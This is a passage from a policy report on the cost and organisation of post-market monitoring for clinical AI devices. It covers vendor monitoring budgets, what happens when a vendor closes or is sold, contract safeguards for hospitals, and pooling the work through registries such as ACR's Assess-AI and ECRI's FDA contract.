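| Compare flags with radiologists' reports | 0 | 20 | 28 |
| Investigate alarms | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Write up results for customers and regulators | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 40 | 38 |

The 28-hour figure for the hospital depends on someone being able to search the reports for bleeds and then read only the cases where the tool and the radiologist disagreed. There would be about 28 of these cases a month, at five minutes each.

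With three hospitals, the vendor spends 360 hours a year on monitoring, about a fifth of one full-time job. At $100 an hour that is $36,000, or $12,000 per customer. With 300 hospitals, the cost per customer drops to about $4,100. If each hospital pays $40,000 a year, monitoring takes 30% of the vendor's revenue with three hospitals and 10% with 300. That is a large expense for a start-up, but one that already pays twenty salaries can afford it.

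The 38 hours of staff time at each hospital are harder to get, because they have to come from someone who already has other duties and the product seems to work.

The budget is this small only because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Routine care doesn't supply the correct answers for a sepsis tool, so clinicians would have to spend 67 hours reading the 400 charts in the earlier example to get one imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Before a small company chooses a product, it should ask whether the hospital's records will contain the correct answer without extra work, since that affects the cost of monitoring more than the number of customers does.

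### When the vendor is sold or closes

Woebot Health ran a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, mostly using answers its staff had written in advance. It closed the app on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorization.

A closure like this ends the monitoring along with the product. Patients who used the chatbot in May had nobody to tell in August if its advice had harmed them. A cloud service at least stops when its vendor closes, but if the brain-bleed company installed its software on the hospitals' own servers and then went bankrupt, the software would keep producing flags. No one would investigate a complaint, adjust the threshold for a new scanner or warn the other two hospitals.

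The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires governments to make sure that a bankrupt maker's technical documentation stays available to the authorities, but it doesn't assign anyone to keep monitoring the product. In the United States, hospitals must still report deaths and serious injuries, though a report sent to the maker would reach nobody.

A sale is less abrupt but can be just as damaging. The new owner gets the complaint files and the legal duties, but it may not get the engineer who remembers why one hospital has a different threshold. It may also move customers to its own product or replace the underlying model. The current owner of the TruDi surgical system, for example, is defending it against injury claims, though a different company added machine learning to it.

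Hospitals can protect themselves cheaply while the vendor is financially healthy. The contract can require 90 days' notice of a closure, a copy of all scores and versions in a readable format, and a date on which installed software switches itself off unless someone renews it. The switch-off date is worth insisting on because a hospital can plan for losing its flags on a known day.

### Registries and ECRI's contract

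If neither a small vendor nor its customers can do enough monitoring alone, they can pool the work. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry already collects nearly all the data needed to check a triage tool's accuracy. A registry can also compare products, which no vendor can do. If three companies' bleed detectors all lost sensitivity at hospitals with the same new scanner, the scanner would be the likely cause, and the brain-bleed company would learn this even if only one of its customers had that scanner.

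ECRI's contract with FDA could extend the idea beyond radiology. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3, after Schabacker described it at a conference in November. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time, which would complement the reporting network it opened to AI errors in August. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. Yesil writes that the gap in tracking devices after deployment "is now closing", but that seems premature because ECRI is still recruiting hospitals.

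Supporters of pooling can argue that it relieves small vendors of work they struggle to do. A registry builds the data connection once, pays the statisticians and has no product of its own to defend. In the budget above, the brain-bleed company could save most of the 20 hours it spends per hospital comparing flags with reports, and some of the fixed hours. Buyers would also find the registry's results more believable than a table on the company's own website.

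Pooling data in a registry doesn't add cases for a product used at only a few hospitals. Three hospitals that each see 50 bleeds a month have 150 in total, whether the vendor or a registry counts them. If only one of the three joins, the registry gets 50 cases, while the vendor could collect all 150. A registry may also have to withhold figures for a product with so few customers, because readers could identify the hospitals.

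Pooling shifts work and expense to independent hospitals with a single AI tool. Each would have to connect its systems, pass a privacy review and often pay a fee, all to monitor one product, and these hospitals are the least likely to be checking their tools now. A large hospital would probably save time. Without pooling, a hospital with twelve AI tools from twelve vendors, each asking for 38 hours a year, would spend 456 hours, about a quarter of a full-time job. One shared connection should take far less.

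Pooling therefore saves the most effort for vendors with large customers, and those vendors needed the least help. A vendor with small customers could offer to pay their registry fees. This is simpler than paying for data and leaves the analysis to someone else, but it would raise the anti-kickback question again. FDA could avoid that problem by using ECRI's contract to pay for the connections at independent and critical access hospitals, instead of recruiting the academic centers that will probably volunteer first.
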